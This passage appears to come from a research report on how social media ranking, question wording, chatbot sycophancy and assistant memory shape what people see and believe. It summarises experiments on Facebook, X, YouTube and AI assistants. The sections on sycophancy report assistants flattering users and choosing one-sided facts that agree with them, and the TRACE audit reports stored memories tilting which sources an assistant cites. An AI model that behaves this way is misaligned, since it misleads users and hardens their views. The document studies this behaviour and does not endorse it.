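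When Guess and colleagues switched off Facebook's ranking in a 2020 experiment, people saw more political posts, but also more posts from untrustworthy sources, whose share rose by over two-thirds. The ranking had therefore been removing both posts that citizens need (misses, in the example of the planning officer's inbox) and posts that nobody needs (correct rejections). Political knowledge did not change significantly, so either people learned little from the extra political posts or they could get the same information elsewhere.

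A third experiment in the Meta project gives weak evidence that omissions from a feed can leave people less informed. The researchers removed every reshared post from some users' feeds, which cut the share of untrustworthy news sources from 6.2 to 2.5 per cent but also reduced political news. Iyer reports that people in the sample knew less of the news afterwards, although the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero once the researchers weighted the results to represent Facebook's users.

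### Cutting like-minded posts

Tilt matters mainly if it hardens opinions, and the 2020 experiments tested whether it does on a large scale. Nyhan and colleagues kept their change in place from 24 September to 23 December, with 23,377 participants. On a typical day, the average person in the comparison group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, compared with 92 out of 255 in the treated group.

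After the election, the researchers compared the two groups on eight measures, including how extreme people's views were, how much warmer they felt towards their own party than the other one, and whether they believed false claims. They found no detectable difference on any measure. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight. They also looked for effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views or very one-sided feeds, and found none in 272 tests.

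Part of the explanation may be that Facebook contains little politics. About 7 per cent of the posts a typical user sees are political. If the same share applied to the 51 like-minded posts a day that the experiment removed, it took away three or four political posts a day from people who also encountered politics through television, colleagues and family. The treated users also partly offset the change, because they became more likely to like, share or comment on the congenial posts they still saw.

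Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation or other key attitudes either, although people with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms. Removing reshared posts did not detectably change polarisation. Three different changes to the feed therefore altered what people saw and did, but their politics stayed about the same.

### Slanting the recommendations on purpose

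For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues only made feeds less one-sided. Liu and colleagues made recommendations more one-sided, using a copy of YouTube's interface filled with real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. Each participant started with an assigned video, then chose the next one from a list of four, up to four times. In the balanced version, two of the four took the same side as the video just watched, and in the slanted version three did. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants gave their opinions about a week before and again right after. The researchers recruited 8,883 people across three experiments of this design and a fourth of a different design.

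Compared with balanced lists, slanted lists lowered the share of liberal videos that conservatives chose by 12 percentage points and raised the share that liberals chose by 6 points. In every group of liberals and conservatives, people also picked videos that matched their politics 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict, which is selective exposure in addition to the filter's effect.

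Opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), almost all the differences were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from the same minimum-wage experiment, where slanted lists moved conservatives 0.03 further towards the conservative end and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. A shift of 0.04 would result if about one participant in six moved one step on every five-point question.

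The questions were sensitive enough to detect other effects. Among moderates shown slanted lists, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. This difference was not detectable among moderates shown balanced lists.

A better objection is that the slant was weaker than it sounds. The list favoured the side of the last video watched, so a single choice from the other side reversed the slant. Somebody choosing at random would pick a video from the starting side 75 per cent of the time at the first choice, 62.5 per cent at the second, and about 56 and 53 per cent at the last two. That averages 62 per cent, only 12 points more than in the balanced version. A recommender that used a long record of the user's viewing would not change direction so easily, but the recommendations that Liu and colleagues used took no account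 of anybody's viewing history.

The fourth experiment avoided this weakness by showing 1,032 people a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos, with no choice of what to watch. The videos either stayed equally extreme throughout or became more extreme. The increase in extremity made no detectable difference, though moderates did respond to which side the videos took, as they had before. Together the experiments are good evidence that a one-sided session of half an hour or less doesn't transform most people's views, but they are weak evidence about the effects of a year of such sessions.

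### Changing how hostile a feed is

Researchers who vary the balance between the two sides may be varying the wrong thing, because a feed of thoughtful articles from one's own party can have the same share of like-minded posts as a feed of insults about the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) therefore varied the hostility of people's feeds on X. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title, but the figures here come from the 2024 preprint.

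Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it reached the screen. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these. The extension left the feed unchanged for three days. For the next week, it either moved hostile posts far down the feed or added extra ones that matched the user's politics. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in the experiment that moved hostile posts down and 529 were in the one that added them. Each experiment had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed.

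Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. The results support each other because they point in opposite directions, as expected, and ratings collected inside the feed during the week showed the same pattern. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

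Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. That comparison conveys the size of the effects but could mislead about the long run. If a reader's feelings kept shifting by two degrees a week, they would cross the entire scale within a year, so the effect must fade or level off at some point. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, too soon to show how long the change lasted. Effects on anger and sadness, which were clear inside the feed, were no longer detectable in that survey.

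Coldness towards the other party is probably closer to prejudice in the everyday sense than any opinion about the minimum wage, so this experiment is the most direct evidence that a feed can strengthen prejudice. But it does not show that personalisation is the cause, because it pushed down hostile posts from both sides. A feed that used no information about the user could do the same harm by ranking angry posts higher for everybody.

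### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Unlike Piccardi and colleagues, who designed their own ranking, Gauthier and colleagues tested the one that X used. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and then surveyed them. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people who completed the study had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest had been using the chronological one, so the researchers could observe some people switching the algorithm on and others switching it off.

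Switching it on moved people to the right on current issues. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, people who switched were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

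Switching the algorithm on shifted people's answers by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it off shifted them by only 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero even though the group was three times as large. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

The difference seems to come from whom people follow. Suppose the planning officer turns the algorithm on, sees several posts by a cycling campaigner she had never heard of, and follows him. When she turns it off, she still sees his posts, because a chronological feed shows everyone she follows. Gauthier and colleagues found this pattern in the accounts of about 2,400 participants. People who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially activists. As a result,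 the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher. People who had switched it off kept following the same kinds of account. Using a right to turn off profiling may therefore not undo the effects profiling has already had.

Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that people who had sought out the chronological feed differ from those who kept the default, perhaps in how much control they like to have, and react differently to the same posts. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that they could not adjust for personality.

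The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely changed. It looks like reinforcement of an existing view among Republicans and more like ordinary persuasion among independents, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. Unlike the chronological feed, the algorithmic one ranked posts for each user, brought in accounts the user did not follow, and favoured conservative posts for everyone. To isolate the effect of personalisation, researchers would need a third group whose feed brought in similar posts but ranked them identically for all users.

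### The dispute over the null results

The findings from X have reopened the question of what the Meta experiments showed. Those experiments altered the feeds of people who already used Facebook or Instagram, often for years. If an algorithm has most of its effect early, by introducing people to accounts they then follow, an experiment that changes it later would find nothing. Nyhan and colleagues had raised a similar possibility, and warned that removing like-minded posts might not reduce polarisation as much as adding them would increase it. But they found no sign that the effect varied with how long people had been on Facebook. The argument also cannot explain why Liu and colleagues found almost no effects when they made recommendations more one-sided.

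Experiments in which people leave a platform might settle this, since people who deactivate their accounts also stop seeing posts from the accounts they followed. A 2018 study of Facebook deactivation reported lower polarisation, but Messing points out that its index included how much news people saw that matched their views, which is a possible cause of polarisation rather than a part of it. Without that item, Messing notes, the result is no longer statistically significant.

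The size of the effects is also in dispute. Tom Cunningham argues in the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that the Meta experiments were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to polarisation. The estimated effect of six weeks of altered ranking on feelings towards the parties was under 0.03 standard deviations, while polarisation across the country has grown by 1.1 standard deviations. If an effect of 0.03 built up every six weeks and never faded, it would reach 1.1 in about four and a half years. Persuasion usually fades, so this is a generous upper limit, but an effect too small to notice in one autumn could still matter over a decade. Cunningham thinks there are other reasons to doubt that social media is the main cause. One, mentioned by Messing, is that hostility between parties has fallen in Britain, Germany and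 Japan, where people also use social media.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) make a more specific complaint. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and the paper by Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent after election day. The comparison group in the chronological-feed experiment had therefore spent part of the study using an algorithm that did more than usual to limit misinformation.

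This most weakens the finding about untrustworthy content. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 per cent less of it than the chronological one. If the emergency changes had reduced such content by the full 24 per cent throughout the study, the ordinary algorithmic feed would have contained only about 22 per cent less. The true correction is probably smaller, because the drop began about 40 days into the 91-day experiment, but it can't be calculated exactly because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. The result about opinions is still a fair comparison between a chronological feed and Facebook's ranking in late 2020, but it is a worse guide to the ranking in an ordinary month. Both groups in the like-minded experiment had the emergency changes, so the changes cannot explain why the groups ended up with the same opinions.

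Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, and they answered the criticism in a letter to *Science*. Meta told the journal's editor that it had been open about the changes. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Wagner had earlier praised the studies as rigorous but found that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence. The teams that studied X avoided this problem by working without the company. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) supports this approach because platforms rarely agree to collaborate. However, the teams could not know whether X changed its algorithm during their experiments.

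Even a perfectly documented experiment on individuals would miss some effects. When researchers give one person a chronological feed, her friends still have ranked ones, and the ranking influences what they read, write and pass on to her. Guess and colleagues listed this as a possible reason for their null result. Politicians and publishers also adapt to whatever the ranking rewards. People with either kind of feed then see their posts, so comparing the two groups doesn't reveal the change. If X's algorithm has made campaigners angrier in general, for example, none of the experiments described here could detect it. To detect such effects, researchers would have to assign whole communities to different rankings and wait long enough for the people who write the posts to respond.

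## How the wording of a question shapes an assistant's answer

A feed has to infer a reader's leanings from past behaviour, but people often reveal theirs to an AI assistant in the question itself. Someone who asks "Why do cycle lanes fail?" probably believes that they do. An assistant can therefore give a one-sided answer even if it has no record of the person.

The wording of a question makes tilt harder to measure, because the question itself gives the system information about the user. The natural baseline is the assistant's answer to a neutral wording of the same question. Any difference between that answer and the one the user gets comes partly from the user, who chose the words, and partly from the assistant, which can follow the slant of the wording, exaggerate it or correct it.

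### From a question to an answer

Suppose the question comes from a shopkeeper who will lose the parking spaces outside his shop to the planning officer's cycle lane. An assistant that searches the web interprets his question, writes search queries, retrieves documents, picks sources and writes a single answer. His slant can enter or be lost at any of these steps. Comparing his question with a neutral one, "Do cycle lanes work?", shows this.

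The shopkeeper's question assumes failure, so a direct answer is a list of causes. The neutral question can be answered with yes, no or "it depends on the street". An assistant could challenge the shopkeeper's assumption, but only by departing from what he asked. Wording can also affect whether an AI answer appears at all. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that Google showed an AI Overview, its AI-written summary, for 86.2 per cent of one set of questions but only 76.5 per cent of the same questions cut down to keywords.

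According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted search queries, sometimes using stored memories of the user. It then reviews the results and may send more specific queries. Google's *Introducing AI Mode in Australia* explains that AI Mode in Google Search splits a question into subtopics and issues many queries at once.

An assistant that rewrites a question as a search query could remove the question's slant or preserve it. "Cycle lanes evidence" would suit questions from either side, while "reasons cycle lanes fail" would keep the slant. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but it did not broaden searches consistently, and opposite searches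 about caffeine still left people with different beliefs. Follow-up queries can increase the slant. If the first results describe a lane that a council removed, the next query may be about that lane.

Retrieval favours documents that match the query. Suppose the web holds ten good articles on the benefits of cycle lanes and ten on their problems. A neutral query might retrieve three of each, while "reasons cycle lanes fail" might retrieve one on benefits and five on problems. This can happen even if the search engine has no bias against cycle lanes, because articles about failure match a query about failure better.

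If the assistant cites only three of those six articles, it may well leave out the one on benefits. A list of links would at least have shown the shopkeeper that article's headline, even if he chose not to open it, but a finished answer doesn't show what the assistant left out. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), an audit of five search systems using 11,000 real queries, found that biases in the choice of sources compounded when the systems wrote their answers.

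The wording of a question can also affect how a model answers from documents it has already retrieved. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested language models that answered health questions from retrieved documents. The models answered correctly most often when the question leaned towards the correct answer, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it leaned the other way. This order was the same for every model and dataset, and the effect of a question that leaned the wrong way often outweighed that of helpful documents.

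### How reliably the wording matters

*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and robotics, expanded into 54,756 questions. In one case, a customer wants to sue a national chain in small claims court although the local branch has closed. In the paper's illustration, the model answers yes to both "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?", although the second answer should be no.

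Models with strong average accuracy could score near zero on a stricter measure, which counts a case only if the model answers every version correctly. Each case in the yes-or-no format has at least 54 versions, so a model that answered each one correctly 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 6 per cent of cases. The near-zero scores show that at least one rewording will usually lead a model to answer wrongly, but they don't show that a typical rewording will. The models were also fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial assistants may be more consistent.

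Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, found no significant relationship between the slant of a question and the slant of Google's answer (p = 0.08). They worded each of 118 questions about pregnancy and baby care positively, neutrally and negatively, for example by asking whether a food is safe or unsafe, and judged by hand whether each of the 354 answers focused on benefits, harms or both. They suggest that earlier studies found a relationship because those studies did not control for the topic and the type of question.

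A p-value of 0.08 does not rule out a modest effect, but if Google had routinely echoed the question, 354 answers would probably have shown it. The subject may explain part of the difference. Many questions about safety in pregnancy have an established answer, and Google applies extra scrutiny to health content. The reworded questions were also yes-or-no, and so assumed less than "Why do cycle lanes fail?" Slanted wording is therefore likely to affect answers more on disputed subjects, where an assistant can find respectable documents for either side.

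### Asking a chatbot instead of a search engine

People may also slant their questions more with a chatbot than with a search engine. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested this in an early experiment with 115 people in the United States. Each person researched one disputed policy: universal health care, student debt relief, or federal funding for "sanctuary" cities, which limit cooperation with immigration enforcement. One group used a conventional search engine that listed articles. The other two used a GPT-4 chatbot, which gave links to its sources in only one of the groups.

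All three systems drew on the same 47 documents for each topic, of which 18 supported the policy, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral. The researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral, so any difference in the questions had to come from how people used the systems.

Everyone made at least three queries. Coders who did not know which system a person had used marked whether each query leaned towards that person's existing opinion, against it or neither way. The researchers then subtracted the share of opposing queries from the share of supporting ones. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15.0 with the plain chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that cited sources. People made about three and a half queries each, so with either chatbot the supporting queries outnumbered the opposing ones by roughly half a query per person.

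Sharma and colleagues suggest that people write more expressively to a chatbot and may treat the exchange as a social one. One participant told the chatbot that American college was "disgusting overpriced and greedy" before asking about loan forgiveness, a complaint few people would type into a search box.

The slanted questions did not detectably change people's stated opinions. On a six-point scale, the average shift towards a person's existing view was 0.03 with the search engine, 0.08 with the plain chatbot and −0.08 with the chatbot that cited sources. The short essays people wrote afterwards favoured the writer's own side about equally in all three groups. The neutral chatbot probably gave fairly balanced answers even to leading questions.

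One difference did appear afterwards, when everyone read two new articles, one from each side. Chatbot users agreed more with the article that matched their views than with the opposing one, by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for search engine users. Sharma and colleagues count this as a form of polarisation. It is weaker evidence of polarisation than a change of opinion would be, though it could affect which information people accept next.

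The search engine users could also be selective about which articles they opened. On average, they opened 4.5 that supported their views and 3.3 that opposed them. Chatbot users received a summary instead of a list, so some of the selective exposure may have shifted from choosing articles to wording questions, without increasing overall.

In the second study, the researchers tested chatbots designed to take a side. They recruited 148 new people and compared them with the 75 who had used the neutral chatbot in the first study. An agreeing chatbot drew only on documents that were neutral or supported the user's view, and was instructed to favour that view. An opposing chatbot did the reverse.

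| Average result by type of chatbot | Agreeing | Neutral | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus of congenial queries, in per cent | 42.9 | 15.6 | 12.3 |
| Surplus of congenial sentences in essays, in per cent | 51.7 | 34.8 | 15.6 |
| Shift towards existing view, on a six-point scale | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The agreeing chatbot nearly tripled the surplus of queries that favored people's existing views. This feedback loop resembles the one in a recommender, but it can develop within a few messages and needs no stored profile. The opposing chatbot made people's essays more balanced but did little to broaden their questions. The difference in opinion between the agreeing and neutral groups was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), so it is only suggestive evidence of reinforcement.

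*Learning by Chatting?* (2026), a more recent diary study, supports part of this account. It found that people using ChatGPT to learn about nutrition began with narrower questions about their own circumstances, while people using Google began more broadly, for example by searching for the recommended amounts of each macronutrient. Narrow questions need not favour any opinion, so the study does not confirm that chatting makes people's questions more partisan.

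A search tool's design can affect the range of questions people ask. *MetaCues* (2026) tested a generative search tool with cues to encourage critical engagement. People's queries became more varied on a music topic, but the increase on a social media topic was not statistically significant.

### From a slanted question to a changed belief

Leung and Urminsky measured how people search unprompted before assigning wording at random to test whether it changes beliefs. When 768 people wrote a search term on topics such as crime, bitcoin or caffeine, 9 to 34 per cent of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic. The lean correlated only weakly with people's prior beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). It also seems to have been mostly unintentional, since only 8 per cent of people in a similar study about food and drink said they had searched to confirm what they believed.

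The researchers then gave 774 people an answer that ChatGPT 3.5 had written to one of two opposite prompts, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs about nuclear energy, crime rates and petrol prices differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. The wording alone does not explain such differences, because 251 people who saw identical Google results under different search terms did not differ in their beliefs about caffeine.

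Half a standard deviation is about four times the shift that researchers found when people switched on X's algorithm. But this comparison exaggerates the effect of wording, because the half a standard deviation is the difference between two opposite slants rather than between a slanted question and a neutral one. Leung and Urminsky also measured beliefs soon after people read the answer, and some of the change may have faded later.

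The experiment shows persuasion but not reinforcement, because the researchers assigned the prompts without regard to what people already believed. Reinforcement also requires people to choose questions that suit their existing views. An experiment on Google searches about caffeine covered both the choice of search terms and the effect of the results. Some of its 751 participants used their own search terms and others used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Prior beliefs predicted later beliefs somewhat more strongly among people who used their own terms (regression coefficient 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the others).

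The slant of the search terms accounted for only 0.045 of that 0.64, or about 7 per cent of the persistence in people's beliefs. A leading question can noticeably mislead the person who asks it, but the average reinforcement is small because many people ask neutral questions and some ask questions that lean against their own view.

A designer can reduce the effect further. In another experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental ability. One version was instructed to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to cover several perspectives in the same number of words. People who received the broader answers held more positive beliefs about ageing afterwards, and rated the answers no less useful or relevant. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that more breadth is not always better, because on some subjects it would add misinformation.

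### Agreement as a second route

The shopkeeper might also state his opinion: "I think this lane will ruin my business. What does the evidence show?" The question is neutral, but the assistant may still side with him. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Kim and colleagues distinguish it from framing, in which a model reasons from an assumption in the question. A real message can contain both an assumption and an opinion.

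Researchers can isolate sycophancy by asking a model the same question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X". *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* uses this method. If the model answers correctly the first time and adopts the user's error the second time, the added belief is the likely cause. Questions it gets wrong both times do not affect the difference between the two error rates.

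In an early study, *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. On average, the chatbots were 3.02 times as likely to agree as to disagree, with a range from 1.63 to 6.22. The chatbots included GPT-3.5 and two small, older models, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. They also don't separate sycophancy from ordinary agreement, since a chatbot should agree when somebody writes that climate change is a serious threat.

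Headline rates from later tests also need careful interpretation. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes SycEval, a test covering mathematics and medicine that classed 58 per cent of interactions with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as sycophantic. That figure includes cases where the user was right and the model corrected a wrong answer.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal behaviour. The figure is relative, so if people affirmed users' actions in 40 cases out of 100, the models would have done so in about 60.

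The researchers also tested how this agreement affects users in three experiments with 2,405 people. The paper's 2025 preprint describes two of them. In one, 804 people read an imaginary dispute and then an AI response that either endorsed the user's behaviour or reflected the human consensus that the user was wrong. In the other, people discussed a real conflict of their own with an agreeable or less agreeable model for eight rounds. Agreeable responses left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

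This is the kind of reinforcement that matters for the warning about filters. The researchers had modified the agreeable model used in the live chats, but they checked that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. The result therefore applies to ordinary assistants better than it would if the model had flattered users more than commercial models do. However, the experiment concerned personal quarrels, and people may be less easily swayed on subjects they have argued about for years.

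*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. The first had 1,083 participants, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). They discussed gun control with a GPT-4o chatbot that was told to validate their views, told to challenge them, or given no special instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs.

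Iyer reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging one reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity. The second experiment used GPT-5 and extended the tests to abortion, immigration and health care.

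These are small effects from brief conversations, and surveys taken straight afterwards cannot show whether they last. An assistant can reinforce political views when somebody instructs it to agree, but in this experiment GPT-4o did not detectably do so by default, which limits what the results imply about everyday use. The results from personal disputes suggest that a model's usual behaviour can be more worrying on other subjects, so a single rate of sycophancy is a poor guide to the risk on a particular topic.

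### When agreeing and hiding have the same result

An assistant can flatter the shopkeeper without hiding anything from him. It might tell him that he is right to be angry and then describe every good study of cycle lanes, including those in which trade improved. Another assistant might never comment on his opinion but leave out evidence by listing only the lanes that failed.

Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation in their third experiment, which used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some agreeing and disagreeing chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or disputed what the person said. When the chatbots supplied facts, the agreeing ones left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeing ones did, but without facts there was no detectable difference. One-sided facts caused the effect on extremity and certainty, while validation mainly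 affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

The study compared agreeing chatbots with disagreeing ones, so by itself it cannot show how much the congenial facts hardened opinions and how much the opposing facts softened them. It does suggest that reducing praise would not solve the problem if the assistant still chose facts to suit the user. Cheng and colleagues' findings on personal disputes are consistent with this. Iyer notes that they attribute the effects to agreeable responses being less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, which is also an omission.

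When an assistant's agreement with a user determines which facts it includes, agreeing has the same result as omitting facts. Suppose the shopkeeper thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the lane will hurt his trade, or odds of 3 to 2. There are six independent findings: three support his view and should each double those odds, and three oppose it and should each halve them. If he sees all six, they cancel out and he stays at 60 per cent. If he sees only the three that support him, the odds rise eightfold to 12 to 1, or 92 per cent.

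Every finding in that answer could be accurate, and his arithmetic would be correct if the three were a fair sample. But if he knew the assistant would have produced three supporting findings whatever the truth was, he should not have changed his estimate. The harm therefore depends partly on whether he notices that the findings were selected. Rathje and colleagues found that people regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In Sharma and colleagues' second study, people noticed the bias of the chatbot that opposed them but did not rate the one that agreed with them as significantly more biased than the neutral one. Users are therefore likely to make allowances for one-sided evidence mainly when it goes against their views.

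## How an assistant's memory of the user changes what it selects

An assistant that remembers a user's opinion from an earlier conversation can give a slanted answer even to a neutral question. Memory here means the facts about a user that an assistant stores and supplies to the model in later conversations. Researchers can isolate its effect more easily than the effect of wording, because they can ask the same model the same question with and without the stored facts.

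### From a remark to a later answer

Suppose the shopkeeper asks an assistant for help with a letter to the council and mentions that the cycle lane will ruin him. A month later he asks, "Do cycle lanes work?" *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) divides the route from such a remark to a later answer into four stages: contents, retrieval, representation and delivery.

Users choose little of what an assistant stores about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers. Only 4 per cent followed an explicit request to remember something. About half contained psychological information, such as a goal, a belief or a fear of failure, though this share is approximate because a language model classified the memories. ChatGPT wrote these memories during conversations. OpenAI says that since April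 2025 a background process it calls "dreaming" has also compiled memories from users' past chats.

Retrieval picks which stored records an assistant uses to answer a question. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) notes that OpenAI's help pages do not explain how ChatGPT selects memories from past chats. A poor choice can be hard to spot. *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) gives an example from Josh Joseph, the center's chief AI scientist. Someone mentions money worries in passing and asks for career advice weeks later. The assistant steers them towards higher-paying jobs over ones that might suit them better, and they never learn why.

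Representation turns the chosen records into text. "The user opposes the cycle lane" and "The user is worried about losing customers" could both come from the shopkeeper's remark, but the second gives a model less reason to take his side. Delivery then places the text in the model's standing instructions, in a hidden message just before the question, or in files that the model can search. The location affects how much the user can see. Simon Willison, a software developer, praised Anthropic's Claude for searching past chats through tool calls that the user could see, though the design may have changed since.

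The recommender in the planning officer's news app needed many clicks to build its profile of her, a list of numbers with no entry for her opinion of the lane. An assistant's memory can record in one sentence that she supports the lane, and that sentence can influence the next answer, on any subject, without retraining. She can also, in principle, read and delete the sentence, whereas the unnamed numbers would mean nothing to her. But if she turns against the lane, her clicks can gradually change the app's profile, while the sentence stays the same until something replaces it. OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories tend to go stale.

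### The TRACE audit

In April 2026, CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* pointed out that no study had directly tested how features such as memory affect the news sources people see. Hagar ran such a test in October, using TRACE, software that lets a researcher control every instruction, tool and memory an AI system receives.

Six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, such as which party would win the Senate and whether fraud was likely to play a role. Three models were from OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra) and three were from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5). For each question, every model received the same ten search results and could open the full articles. Three results came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones. The tenth made a false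 claim or promoted a conspiracy theory.

Only the memory varied. In the control condition there was none. The other nine conditions each supplied a sentence or two, without any instruction to use it:

- the user identifies as a Republican, or as a Democrat;
- the user works as a college professor, or as a real estate broker;
- the user likes to read a named publisher, which was left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning;
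- the user distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the election;
- the user keeps a houseplant on their desk.

The memory about a houseplant served as a placebo, to test whether having any memory at all changes the citations. Averaged across the models, it had no detectable effect, which suggests that the mere presence of a memory does not explain the changes seen with the political memories.

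Hagar ran every combination of model, question and condition ten times, for 3,000 trials in total, and compared each answer with the same model's no-memory answer to the same question, with the search results in the same order. To score partisan balance, Hagar subtracted the number of left-leaning sources from the number of right-leaning ones among the first three cited, then divided by the number cited. Scores range from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning).

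| Memory | What Hagar measured | Average change | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +33.0 points | 28.7 to 37.7 |
| Likes a centrist publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +32.7 points | 28.0 to 37.3 |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +39.0 points | 34.3 to 43.7 |
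| Republican | Partisan balance | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
| Democrat | Partisan balance | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| Professor | Partisan balance | −0.04 | −0.074 to −0.001 |
| Real estate broker | Partisan balance | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.01 |
| Distrusts the media | Partisan balance | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| Distrusts the media | False or conspiracy article cited anywhere | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |

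A remembered liking for a publisher had by far the clearest effect, but the effect differed between the two companies' models. Without a memory, the Claude models cited about seven of the ten sources and the GPT models about three. The Claude models therefore usually included the preferred publisher already, and the memory mainly moved it up the order. For the GPT models, when the memory named a right-leaning publisher, the share of answers with that publisher among the first three citations rose from 8 to 58 per cent for GPT-6 Luna and from 24 to 78 per cent for the other two. When an assistant cites so few sources, one remembered sentence can determine whether the reader sees a publisher at all.

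The Republican memory's effect was equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. All six models moved in that direction, but the change was individually significant only for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. This is tilt, since the selection moved towards the user's side, but it also made the selection more even, because every model's first three citations leaned left without a memory, by between 0.10 and 0.36. GPT-6.1 Sol had the strongest lean and moved the furthest, by 0.24, which still left it slightly to the left of centre.

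The Democratic memory had a smaller and less certain effect. The shift to the left was statistically significant compared with the houseplant memory, but not compared with no memory. Hagar suggests that the models had less room to move because they already leaned left. That can only be part of the explanation, because each pool held three left-leaning sources and the score could have fallen to −1.

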